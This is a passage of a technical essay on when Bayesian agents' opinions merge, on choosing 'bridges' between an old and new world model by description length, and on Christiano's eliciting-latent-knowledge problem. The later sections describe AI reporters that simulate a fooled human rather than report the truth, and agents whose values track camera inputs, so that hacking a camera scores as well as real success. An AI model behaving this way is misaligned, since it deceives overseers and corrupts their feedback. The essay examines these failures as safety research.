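Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when absolute continuity fails. They split the first agent's prior into two parts:

P = δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ.

Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pₛ is singular to Q, meaning that some event has probability one under Pₛ and zero under Q. Suppose also that Q gives positive probability to every finite run of observations that is possible under P. Then, under P, the agents merge with probability δ and polarise (dₙ goes to 1) with probability 1 − δ. The first agent gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as dₙ settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

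For example, suppose the first agent gives equal weight to biases of 0.30 and 0.75, and the second is certain of 0.75. Then δ is one half. If the bias is 0.75, the first agent discovers this and the two agree. If it is 0.30, the first agent discovers this but the second remains certain of 0.75, so they end up as far apart as possible. The first agent therefore gives polarisation probability one half, while the second is certain that they will agree.

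Different priors are an obstacle to agreement only if one agent gives an event a probability of exactly zero and the other does not. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are no obstacle, but the agents may polarise if one gives the event 0.000001 and the other gives it zero.

Nielsen and Stewart doubt that absolute continuity is common, and they deny that rationality requires it. They quote Miller and Sanchirico, who argued in 1999 that the condition is popular because of finite and countable cases, where it seems to require only that nobody be dogmatic. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences of coin tosses, so any prior over them has to give some events probability zero, and nothing ensures that two people's priors will give probability zero to the same events.

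Earman suggested that having the same zeros in their priors might be part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this makes the condition true by definition and so can't show that actual researchers meet it. Their criticism is persuasive for agents who choose their priors freely. Agents with universal priors avoid it because they all start from the same list of hypotheses, but this helps only if an agent can actually have a universal prior.

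### Putnam's diagonal sequence and Neth's dilemma

No computable prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Take any computable prior p and build a sequence D one bit at a time:

1. Compute the probability that p assigns to a 1 coming next, given the bits of D so far.
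2. If this probability is below one half, make the next bit a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
3. Repeat.

D is computable because p is. p assigns each bit of D a probability of at most one half given the bits before it, so it assigns the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the whole sequence probability zero.

We can try this on a prior that gives equal density to every bias of a coin. After n bits, k of them 1s, the prior assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1. This probability starts at one half, so D begins with a 0. It then drops to a third, so the next bit is a 1, which brings it back to one half. D therefore keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Although this pattern is very simple, the prior never assigns the next bit a probability above one half.

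Sterkenburg states as a theorem that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on all computable sequences. M_U is reliable on all of them, so it can't be computable. Neth notes that an algorithm can converge to M_U's forecasts in the limit, but any given step isn't guaranteed to bring it closer. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's attempt to get around Putnam's argument fails.

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all such priors converge. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that one can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

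Suppose we assume only that each approximation is a computable probability distribution. By Putnam's argument, each one gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence. But another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, and then the second approximation is not absolutely continuous with respect to the first.

For example, suppose one agent uses the equal-density prior, and a second gives half its weight to that prior and half to the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … Both priors are computable. If the alternating sequence is the true one, the second agent becomes practically certain of it, while the first keeps forecasting roughly fifty-fifty. Before seeing any data, the second agent gives this outcome probability one half.

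Neth's two approximations may start from different reference machines or approximate the same machine's prior by different methods. In either case, the difference between them may never disappear.

There seems to be no published reply to Neth, but he answers a referee's objection that an agent might hold the uncomputable prior as its real opinion and use the approximation only to work out what that opinion is. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that it is possible, because plausibly any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. He leaves open the hard question of what it takes for an agent to have a particular prior.

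Another solution is to require all approximations to rule out the same events. Suppose two agents use the same computable list of hypotheses and take only the weights from their reference machines, keeping every weight above zero. The argument about mixtures then applies unchanged, and the agents' opinions merge.

Neth foresees this kind of repair and objects that the list has to leave out some computable sequences, so the agents would be making a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. He is right, and this is a serious problem for a universal theory of induction. It is much less serious for an agent with a finite list of candidate bridges, which can give every bridge on the list some weight whichever machine it uses. If it does, all the machines agree about which bridges are possible.

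The choice of machine can matter in practice when a search for short programs stops after a fixed time, because the search may find a hypothesis on one machine and miss it on another. If the agent assigns probability zero to any hypothesis it failed to find, more data may never correct the omission.

### Events that the observations never settle

Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorem covers only events that the observations eventually settle. Nielsen and Stewart make this an explicit assumption, called complete evidence. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, likewise assume that the information eventually captures every proposition of interest.

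A quantity that nobody observes directly can still meet this condition. For example, the share of heads in an infinite run of tosses reveals a coin's bias. Other propositions make no difference to the data, however long the agents watch.

Nielsen and Stewart adapt an example from work on imprecise probabilities to show that a single piece of shared evidence can turn agreement into sharp disagreement. Two agents give a proposition G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both consider a coin fair and its tosses independent of G. Let A be the claim that either G is true and the first toss lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Before the toss, both agents give A a probability of one half. If both see the coin land heads, they know that A is true exactly when G is, so the first agent's probability for A falls to 0.1 and the second agent's rises to 0.9.

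Suppose the agents keep watching the coin but never observe anything that bears on G. Neither has ruled out anything that the other allows, so absolute continuity holds in both directions. They agree perfectly about all future tosses, as the theorem implies, but their probabilities for G stay at 0.1 and 0.9 even after a trillion tosses. If we count G among the events, the distance between the agents remains 0.8, which is neither consensus nor polarisation. With complete evidence, both agents would have given such an outcome probability zero.

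The claim that a particular bridge is the right one can be in the same position as G. Two agents with different reference machines may give positive weight to each of two bridges, but in different proportions. If the bridges assign different probabilities to future observations, the data can move both agents towards the same answer. If the bridges are observationally equivalent, the theorem guarantees only that the agents will agree about what their sensors will show. They can keep disagreeing about which old states the new ones correspond to, and therefore about what the new states are worth.

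## What does more data do to the odds between rival bridges?

If two bridges go with the same world model, and that model alone determines how probable the observations are, more data does not change the odds between the bridges. If the bridges make different predictions, observations change the odds, and the influence of the reference machine fades much as it does in sequence prediction. Both results follow from Bayes' rule once we specify the hypotheses.

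### Hypotheses with two parts

Let each hypothesis be a pair (m, φ), where m is a candidate for the new world model and φ is a bridge from its states to those of the old one. The prior then has two factors:

P(m, φ) = P(m) · P(φ given m).

Under the simplicity rule, P(φ given m) is proportional to 2^(−K_U(φ)), taken over the bridges whose shape fits m.

We also need the probability of the data D under each pair. The model's own rules determine the probability of D, and the agent uses φ only afterwards, to work out what the states are worth. Therefore P(D given m, φ) = P(D given m), and Bayes' rule gives

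P(φ given m, D) = P(D given m) · P(φ given m) / P(D given m) = P(φ given m).

The likelihood cancels. For two bridges this means

P(φ₁ given m, D) / P(φ₂ given m, D) = 2^(K_U(φ₂) − K_U(φ₁)),

and D does not appear on the right-hand side.

More data doesn't change the odds between the bridges, just as it doesn't change the odds between two programs that print the same sequence. If φ₁ takes 20 bits to describe on machine U and φ₂ takes 23, the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of φ₁. If they take 24 and 22 bits on machine V, the odds there stay at 4 to 1 in favour of φ₂.

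The agent also can't find out which bridge is right by watching itself act. Its actions may depend on its beliefs about φ, but it already knows those beliefs.

### Unidentified parameters

Statisticians call a quantity like φ unidentified. The Bayesian definition goes back to Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*. Suppose we split a model's unknowns into θ₁ and θ₂. Then θ₂ is unidentified if someone who already knew θ₁ could learn nothing about θ₂ from the data. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, add that this is the case exactly when the likelihood does not depend on θ₂. That is the condition we just used, with m as θ₁ and φ as θ₂.

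Bayesians have disagreed about how much this matters. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, treat this remark as typical of the confusion around the subject. Lindley was right about the calculation, because a proper prior always yields a posterior, from which an agent can compute its odds on φ. But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, pointed out that for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior, which he called the absence of a Bayesian free lunch.

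*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) illustrates this with an HIV survey that took blood from 787 people. Of the tests, 699 came back negative and 52 positive, and 36 results were missing. How common HIV is depends on what share of the missing results would have been positive. If none would have been, 6.6 percent of the sample had HIV, and if all would have been, 11.2 percent did. Gustafson starts with a prior that treats every possible share as equally likely, and the posterior for the share is the same flat distribution whatever the data are. A far larger survey would measure the rates of positive, negative and missing results very precisely without narrowing the share at all.

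The share of positives among the missing results corresponds to the bridge, and the observed rates correspond to the world model. We need the share to get from the rates to the quantity we care about, but the survey contains no information about that share.

San Martín and González show that a prior can make an unidentified bridge identified only by giving some hypotheses probability zero. In their example, the data are noisy measurements of |a|, the size of an unknown number a. No amount of data reveals whether a is positive or negative unless the prior rules out one of the signs. Every reference machine gives every candidate bridge some weight, so the choice of machine doesn't affect which bridges the data can't separate, only the odds between them.

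### Learning about the bridge through the model

The odds stay fixed for a given world model. An agent that is unsure which model is right can still change its overall opinion of a bridge, because

P(φ given D) = Σ P(φ given m) · P(m given D), summed over the candidate models m.

Data change the second factor. Suppose two candidate models have the same states but different dynamics, and that φ₁ and φ₂ are the only bridges. On the agent's machine, φ₁ has a probability of 0.9 given the first model and 0.2 given the second. If the models start out equally likely, the overall probability of φ₁ is 0.55. Once the data have raised the second model's probability to 0.99, the overall probability of φ₁ falls to 0.207. The agent has gone from slightly favouring φ₁ to favouring φ₂ by almost 4 to 1, although no observation bore directly on the bridge.

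Some of this learning is unavoidable. A bridge has one column for each new state, so a 4 × 5 matrix fits only a corridor of five squares. When an agent learns that its corridor has five squares and not six, it has to drop every 4 × 6 bridge. Gustafson notes that in practice the range of values open to the unidentified part often depends on the identified part, as it does here.

A bridge's probability can change even when the data provide no evidence about the bridge itself. San Martín and González illustrate this with three hypotheses. One of two possible observations has a probability of 1/2 under a₁ and 1/3 under both a₂ and a₃. If the hypotheses start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that observation changes them to 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The probability of a₂ falls only because the data count against a₂ and a₃ together, and the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. San Martín and González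 recommend replacing a₂ and a₃ with a single hypothesis, since nobody will ever learn which of them is true. Merging them doesn't affect a forecaster's predictions, but an agent that needs a bridge can't merge two candidates that assign different values to its states.

Gustafson's survey contains a more deceptive case. A common assumption is that results go missing at random, so that HIV is as frequent among the missing results as among the others. The data can't test this assumption. Yet when he compares a model that makes it with one that leaves the frequency of HIV among the missing results open, the data raise the odds of the first model by a factor of 3.73. This happens because his two priors also differ about how many results go missing, which the data do reveal. The open model's prior makes a missing rate near one half the most likely, while the other prior makes all rates equally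 likely. The actual rate was 4.6 percent, which is more probable under the prior that treats all rates equally. With more data at the same rate, the factor would settle at about 3.8.

The same thing could happen to an agent choosing between bridges. The data might seem to support a particular φ by a factor of four when they actually support a model that is linked to that φ in the prior. If the link comes from description lengths, both the link and the apparent support depend on the reference machine.

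Indirect learning also comes to an end. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, prove that if endless data reveal the identified part exactly, the expected value of an unidentified quantity converges to what the prior said it would be given that part. Applied to bridges, the overall odds converge to the prior odds given the true model m*. If we measure bridges by conditional description length, the limit is

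2^(K_U(φ₂ given O₀, m*) − K_U(φ₁ given O₀, m*)).

The odds between rival bridges still depend on the reference machine U. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (Liao and Simoni, 2013) describes the same division in econometrics, where data often confine a quantity to a range but contain no information about where in the range it lies. As the sample grows, the prior stops affecting conclusions about the range itself but continues to affect conclusions about where the quantity lies within it.

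### When observations do score the bridges

This changes if the bridge is used to make predictions. For instance, an agent might keep the old model's rules about what it observes in each state and use φ to look up which rule applies. A bad bridge then leads to bad forecasts, so P(D given m, φ) depends on φ.

Bayes' rule for two hypotheses says that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data. In logarithms to base 2 the product becomes a sum, so we can count everything in bits. Suppose φ₁ is shorter than φ₂ by ΔK bits, but φ₂ predicts better, by δ bits per observation on average. After n observations, the logarithm of the odds in favour of φ₂ is about

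nδ − ΔK.

It starts out negative, because φ₁ is simpler, and reaches zero when n = ΔK/δ. After that the data have overturned the simplicity ranking.

If ΔK = 40 and δ = 0.01, the simpler bridge starts with a lead of 40 bits, or prior odds of about a trillion to one. The more complex bridge has an advantage of only 0.01 bits per observation, roughly the difference between giving a 50 percent chance to something that happens half the time and giving it 56 percent. That advantage still cancels the lead after 4,000 observations, and after 5,000 the odds are about a thousand to one in favor of the more complex bridge.

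Now suppose the agent uses another machine, and that the machine constant for the two machines is 200 bits, which is in the range Kolmogorov thought reasonable. In the worst case the gap grows by twice the constant, to 440 bits, and the agent needs 44,000 observations to overturn it.

| Advantage of φ₂ per observation | Observations needed with a 40-bit gap | Observations needed with a 440-bit gap |
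|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 4,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.0001 bits | 400,000 | 4,400,000 |
| 0 bits | never | never |

The change of machine could equally favour φ₂. Its description might then be up to 360 bits shorter than its rival's, and it would lead from the start.

The first two rows show the familiar washing out. A different machine delays the verdict, here by a factor of eleven, but doesn't change it. According to Sosa and colleagues, a widely used scale counts odds above 150 to 1 as very strong evidence. Once the odds are even, reaching 150 to 1 takes about 7.2 bits, or about 720 more observations, on either machine.

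The bottom row is the case from the start of this section, where δ is zero. The ratio ΔK/δ then has no finite value, whether the gap is 440 bits or one.

These figures are averages. In the example with forecasts of 50 and 56 percent, chance typically moves the running total after 4,000 observations by about 11 bits, so the actual crossing can easily come a thousand observations early or late.

The formula also assumes that the advantage keeps growing at a steady rate. Two bridges might differ only in what they predict about the agent's first visit to one particular room. If the data from that visit favour φ₂ by five bits, later data won't add to that, and a six-bit simplicity advantage for φ₁ will always outweigh it. The choice of machine washes out only if the total difference in fit grows without limit.

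An agent may also have to choose before the crossing. With δ still at 0.01, 10,000 observations contribute 100 bits in favor of φ₂. That outweighs a gap of 40 bits but not one of 440, so two agents with identical data can pick different bridges, even though both would eventually have chosen φ₂.

### A margin of twice the machine constant

The margin of 2c, which protects the ranking of two equally good bridges from a change of machine, also works for bridges that differ in fit. Write S_U(φ) = K_U(φ) + M(φ) for the total score that the selection rule minimises. The misfit M is the same on every machine. Suppose φ₁ beats φ₂ on U by a gap g, so that S_U(φ₂) − S_U(φ₁) = g. By the invariance theorem, moving to V changes each description length by at most c:

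S_V(φ₁) ≤ S_U(φ₁) + c

S_V(φ₂) ≥ S_U(φ₂) − c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

S_V(φ₂) − S_V(φ₁) ≥ g − 2c.

If g is greater than 2c, the right-hand side is positive, so φ₁ also wins on V. The argument uses only the value of c, so it covers every machine within c bits of U, including machines nobody has built.

This explains the figure of 44,000. On the original machine, φ₂ takes the lead after 4,000 observations, but other machines may still rank φ₁ first. After 44,000 observations, φ₂ has gained 440 bits from the data and leads by 400, which is 2c. With any more data, the agent knows that every machine within 200 bits of its own ranks φ₂ first. If δ is positive, the lead eventually exceeds any fixed margin. If δ is zero, the gap never grows, so a pair that starts inside the margin stays there.

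*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that however much shorter one string's description is than another's, one can construct a universal machine that reverses the order. Such a machine may need to be very different from U, in which case both c and the margin are large. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to a set of machines that someone is prepared to take seriously.

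More data lengthens the agent's sequence of observations but not the bridge, so the machine constant never becomes negligible for the bridge, although it does for long sequences.

### Two bridges for five squares

De Blanc's corridor, in which four squares turn out to be five, contains a pair of bridges that tie exactly. His search split the new middle square almost evenly. Consider instead the two deterministic bridges that keep the rest of his map and send the middle square wholly to one side:

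| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_L sends it to | old 1 | old 2 | old 2 | old 3 | old 4 |
| φ_R sends it to | old 1 | old 2 | old 3 | old 3 | old 4 |

These are mirror images, and flipping both corridors leaves de Blanc's objective unchanged, so the two bridges have exactly the same score.

We can check this by calculating the score. The companion map from old squares to new ones has to be probabilistic, because four old squares can't cover five new ones otherwise, and any new square left out would make the divergence infinite. For φ_L, the best companion works as follows:

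- Old square 1 goes to new square 1 with probability 3/4 and to new square 2 with probability 1/4.
- Old square 2 goes to new squares 2 and 3 with equal probability.
- Old square 3 goes to new square 3 with probability 1/4 and to new square 4 with probability 3/4.
- Old square 4 goes to new square 5.

With this companion, 15 of the 27 comparisons in the objective contribute nothing, and the other 12 add up to 4 + 2(2 + 3 log₂(4/3)), or about 10.49 bits. The best companion for φ_R is the mirror image of this one and gives the same total.

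Splitting the middle square evenly, as de Blanc's search did, lowers the total to about 9.80 bits, which improves the fit by only 0.69 bits. Under the rule that adds description length to misfit, a deterministic bridge still wins if its description is at least one bit shorter. This is plausible because it involves no fractions, but whether the description is shorter depends on the machine.

De Blanc's objective contains no sample size, so the 0.69 bits do not grow even after a million steps in the corridor, and a single bit of description length can permanently outweigh them. Multiplying the misfit by the number of observations would make the even split eventually win on every machine. But φ_L and φ_R have equal misfit, so this change would not favor either of them over the other, however much data accumulated.

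The agent could score the two bridges on its actual observations. If it predicts with the five-square model, neither bridge affects the forecasts, so the odds can't change. If it uses the new model for movement and the bridge only to look up the end signals, the two bridges still give identical forecasts, because old squares 2 and 3 both give the signal "neither".

The forecasts differ only if the agent also uses the old model for movement. Suppose it stands on the middle square and steps left. φ_L maps the middle square to old square 2, so the agent expects to see the left end after the step, but it doesn't. φ_R maps the middle square to old square 3, so the agent correctly expects to see neither end. If it steps right instead, φ_R gives the wrong prediction and φ_L the correct one. If the agent assigns 98 percent probability to the signal it expects and 1 percent to each of the other two,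 each wrong prediction adds 6.6 bits to that bridge's log loss.

An agent that walks back and forth between the left end and the middle would therefore find φ_L wrong once per lap, and φ_R would overcome a 40-bit handicap after seven laps. An agent that walks between the middle and the right end would collect equally strong evidence for φ_L, because the middle square is two steps from the left end, as old square 3 was, and two steps from the right end, as old square 2 was. If an agent uses both halves equally, the evidence is tied. Observations scored this way measure which half of the corridor the agent prefers, which is a poor reason to translate its values one way rather than the other.

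*On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) deals with a similar symmetry in medical testing. Two imperfect tests indicate whether people have been exposed to something, but nobody knows for certain who has. If we swap the labels "exposed" and "unexposed" and adjust the tests' error rates to match, the data are exactly as probable as before. Gustafson rules out the swapped version by assuming that each test does better than chance, which is usually safe. We can't make a similar assumption about the corridor, because its left and right halves differ only in name.

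That leaves description length to break the tie. For any reference machine U, we can build a second one, U′, that runs the same programs but reverses the order of the rows and columns of any matrix before printing it. U′ is also universal, since a program can reverse a matrix in advance to cancel the effect. A program that prints φ_L on U prints φ_R on U′, and vice versa. So if φ_L is three bits shorter than φ_R on U, it is three bits longer on U′. The two machines differ only by a short instruction for reversing a matrix, and neither is more natural than the other. Unless the two description lengths on U are exactly equal, switching from U to U′ changes which bridge is selected, however long the agent walks the corridor.

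This doesn't matter for the agent's original goal of reaching the right end. But if its goal had been to stand on old square 2, an agent on the middle square would already have achieved it according to φ_L, and would have to step left according to φ_R.

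## Can bridges that fit equally well disagree about what is valuable?

Two bridges can agree on every scene that anyone has checked and still assign opposite values to an unchecked one. The two corridor bridges were mirror images, so there was no reason to prefer either one. The problem is worse if one bridge is clearly right and the simplicity rule picks the other. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where this may happen, and a theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour has a similar structure.

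### A cat, or a picture of a cat

Christiano imagines a human and an AI system with different models of the same world. The human's model has a set S of possible histories, a prior P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce, such as a video of a room. The AI's model has its own histories S′, prior P′ and function O′, which gives the same kind of video. People ask the AI questions in human terms, but its model may describe only small moving parts and have no category for cats. To answer, the AI needs a map from S′ to S. This map is a bridge, with the AI's model as the new model and the human's as the old, although the two belong to different minds.

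The intended map, c (not the machine constant), groups the small parts into objects that people recognise. If the AI's model contains a cat in the room, c maps that state to "there is a cat". If the model contains an empty room and a hacked camera that shows a cat, c maps that state to "the picture is faked".

The indirect map, c*, goes through the observations. It uses O′ to predict the video, then works out what a human would believe after watching it:

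c*(s′) = P(s given O(s) = O′(s′)).

For example, suppose the human's prior gives 30 percent to a cat, 69.9 percent to an empty room with a working camera, and 0.1 percent to an empty room with a camera hacked to show a cat. A video of a cat rules out the second possibility, so the probability of a real cat becomes 0.3/0.301, or about 99.7 percent.

| State in the AI's model | Video | Result of c | Result of c* |
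|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the room | Cat | Cat | Cat 99.7%, faked 0.3% |
| Empty room, working camera | Empty room | Empty room | Empty room |
| Empty room, hacked camera | Cat | Faked | Cat 99.7%, faked 0.3% |

If a cat in the room is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the hacked camera is worth 0 under c and 0.997 under c*.

The top and bottom rows are the same under c* because it uses only the video from the AI's state. Any two states that produce the same observations get the same value, so an agent that used c* would gain as much from hacking the camera as from fetching a cat. Composing the old utility function with c* therefore turns values about the world into values about inputs, which de Blanc wanted to avoid.

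### Why honest scenes don't separate the two maps

When the camera works, both maps give the same answer. If people check the AI only with yes-or-no questions about such scenes, c and c* both get a perfect score.

Probabilistic answers do differ slightly. On a genuine video of a cat, c assigns probability 1 to the cat being there and c* assigns slightly less, so c* has about 0.0048 bits more log-loss. At that rate, c would overcome a 40-bit disadvantage in description length after about 8,300 such videos. But a variant of c* with just one more instruction can remove this advantage by reporting the human's most probable conclusion as certain.

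Mistakes by the people who check the answers favour the indirect map. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses this in a version of the problem with a diamond in a vault. One part of an AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. A "direct translator" is a reporter that reads the answer from the predictor's own model, as c does. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video, as c* does. If a person is fooled and labels a stolen diamond as safe, the simulator reproduces that label and the translator doesn't, so training on that label favours the simulator. Without such errors, the two reporters score the same on the training data.

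Perfect feedback doesn't guarantee the honest reporter either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody has measured sunshine, so the developers can't reward answers about sunshine according to whether they're true. The paper proves that if a training strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally under every change in the environment, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

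The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. If both reporters are consistent with the behaviour, the outcome depends on the other selection criteria. The rule for choosing bridges favours the shorter description.

### Which map takes fewer bits?

An agent replacing its own world model already has both models. A program that receives them as input can compute c* in a few lines by running O′, conditioning P on the result, and outputting the distribution. To compute c, it also needs the correspondence between the models, such as which arrangements of small parts count as cats and which as hacked cameras.

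*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* applies this comparison to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change by fixed rules. The AI models every cell. The human sees only a coarse picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, each giving the number of live cells in a block of 10⁷ by 10⁷. A new picture arrives every 10⁸ steps. The human explains these pictures in terms of stable patterns called still life, churning "soup", and small moving shapes called gliders.

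Suppose some soup regulates itself so that the counts never change. The intended map reports soup, because the cells keep changing. The indirect map reports still life, because a human who saw constant counts would infer still life. If the human has built a thick wall of still life to protect a glider, this soup can break through the wall while the indirect map continues to report that the wall is intact.

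The post raises the concern that the indirect map needs very few additional bits. Any system that answers human questions about this world has to learn both models anyway, and the indirect map only combines them.

Christiano's own comparison is less one-sided because it counts the bits needed to specify the human's model, which the AI also has to learn in his setup. The AI's model and c together largely determine the human's model, so the bits used to specify c are partly offset by a shorter description of the human's model. The competing system doesn't need c, but it has to specify the human's model another way. It can also reduce the number of bits it needs by using the fact that both models describe the same world.

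He still thought the indirect map would probably be shorter. If people arrive at their world models by looking for simple ones that predict well, a simplicity prior is already close to the best code for those models. There is no particular reason why describing them through c should be as efficient.

He was not very confident in this. He thought the comparison needed concrete examples of both models and of c, and he raised the possibility that c is simple after all. He also suspected that c might be much simpler than c* if the map had to be specified before the human's prior and the observation functions, because c* can't be defined without them. He didn't think human cognition works as the setup assumes, but he intended the setup as a test case for methods of training AI systems to answer honestly.

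These doubts are reasonable for a system that has to learn a human's model from scratch, but they carry less weight for an agent that already has both models. On an ordinary machine, the instructions for c* might take a few hundred bits. The length of c depends on how differently the two models divide up the world. If c is little more than a dictionary, the two bridges could be close in length. If c takes 100,000 bits more than c*, every machine with a machine constant below 50,000 bits relative to the first machine also ranks c* ahead, because changing machines can shift the gap by at most twice the constant. The faked cat then counts as a cat on all of those machines, so their agreement is not evidence that c* is the right bridge.

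### Penalties for complicated reporters

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues' report on the vault, written at ARC, discusses whether penalties on the reporter could favour the direct translator.

Penalising complexity may well favour the translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole human model and a method of inference, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. But the translator's length can increase with the size of the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human's model. For example, a translator that reports how many people are in a room can be fairly short if the predictor models rigid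 bodies, but it has to pass through more and more layers if the predictor models molecules, atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the progression can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the human simulator takes 10 million bits, and the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a very large one. Two reference machines with a constant of 500 bits can rank the reporters differently only when the reporters' lengths are within 1,000 bits of each other, which happens only for predictors near the size at which the translator also takes 10 million bits. For smaller predictors both machines choose the translator, and for larger ones both choose the simulator. These lengths are invented, but a near-tie between descriptions millions of bits long would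 be something of a coincidence.

Another option is to penalise computation time. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to work through the human's model again. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than the complexity penalty. The time penalty fails if inference in the human's model is easy enough on the training questions. The simulator's running time then stays fixed, while the translator may have to read more and more variables as the predictor grows, perhaps many of the 10¹³ in a very large one.

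Another option is to reward reporters that rely on what the predictor computes early. Normally, the predictor has to infer that the diamond has been stolen before it can predict what the camera will show. But a careful robber can reverse this order by first rigging the camera to show the diamond forever, then stealing it only if nobody could notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it, so a human simulator can answer before the translator can.

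A fourth proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, much as a dictionary is specific to one language, whereas a simulator needs only the predicted video and so works with almost any predictor. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of one predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as it would be if it applied the same few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

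In *ELK prize results*, ARC adds that a simulator's model of people may be obfuscated. The simulator can then answer questions as a human would, yet do badly on tests of whether it is useful for predicting human behaviour. Some proposals use such tests to detect simulators, on the theory that a simulator would be useful for this and a translator wouldn't.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible case in which it selects the wrong reporter. These counterexamples show that none of the penalties is always reliable, but they don't show that the penalties usually select the simulator.

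### One behaviour, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an analogue of the bridge problem because it shares the features that cause trouble for bridges: many hypotheses account for everything anyone could observe, they disagree about what is valuable, and the proposal is to choose the simplest. The theorem involves only one world model, though, so no states need to be translated from one ontology to another.

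*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an agent can work out what a person wants from what the person does. The paper describes the person by a policy π, which specifies an action in every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. A planner p, which includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

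Without further assumptions, compatibility doesn't restrict R at all, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large an agent's regret could be, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best result it could have achieved. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible, and observation can't rule that function out.

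A simplicity prior, the usual remedy for results of this kind, doesn't work here. Three degenerate pairs constructed from the policy itself show why. Suppose a person drinks coffee in the morning and tea at night.

| Planner | Reward | What an agent serving this reward would want |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (p_π): outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy (p_g): takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | The person to carry on exactly as now |
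| Anti-greedy (−p_g): takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | The person to do anything else |

All three predict coffee in the morning and tea at night. None includes a desire to be awake during the day or to sleep at night, which is the sort of explanation we would give.

The agent can't narrow down the compatible planner-reward pairs by watching the person for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that it knows the person's policy in every state, including states the person may never reach. Every compatible pair predicts exactly those actions, so further observations leave the odds between the pairs unchanged, as with bridges that share a world model. Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences the same, and watching a perfectly rational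 person in enough different environments can settle many other questions. That method fails when the planner is unknown, because behaviour in a new environment is evidence only about the planner and reward combined.

### What counts as a reasonable language

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claims are false in some programming languages. One could design a language in which the string "0" encodes the pair we would consider reasonable and every other pair takes an enormous program. They therefore restrict the claims to languages that can carry out four operations cheaply. Each operation starts from a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π:

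- F₁ produces (p_π, 0), the indifferent planner with zero reward.
- F₂ produces (p_g, R_π), the greedy planner with a reward for following π.
- F₃ produces (−p_g, −R_π), the anti-greedy version.
- F₄ produces (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as its negative.

The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any of these operations can add to the length of a description:

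max [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)], over all pairs (p, R) and all four operations.

L is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c, a number of bits that someone has to judge to be small. The language with the special string "0" fails this test because F₁ turns a pair with a one-character description into one with an enormous description.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages meet the criterion with a low c, because finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. They leave open what makes a language reasonable in general, but the criterion doesn't look rigged, since it concerns basic operations such as applying a function and changing a sign and has nothing to do with human psychology.

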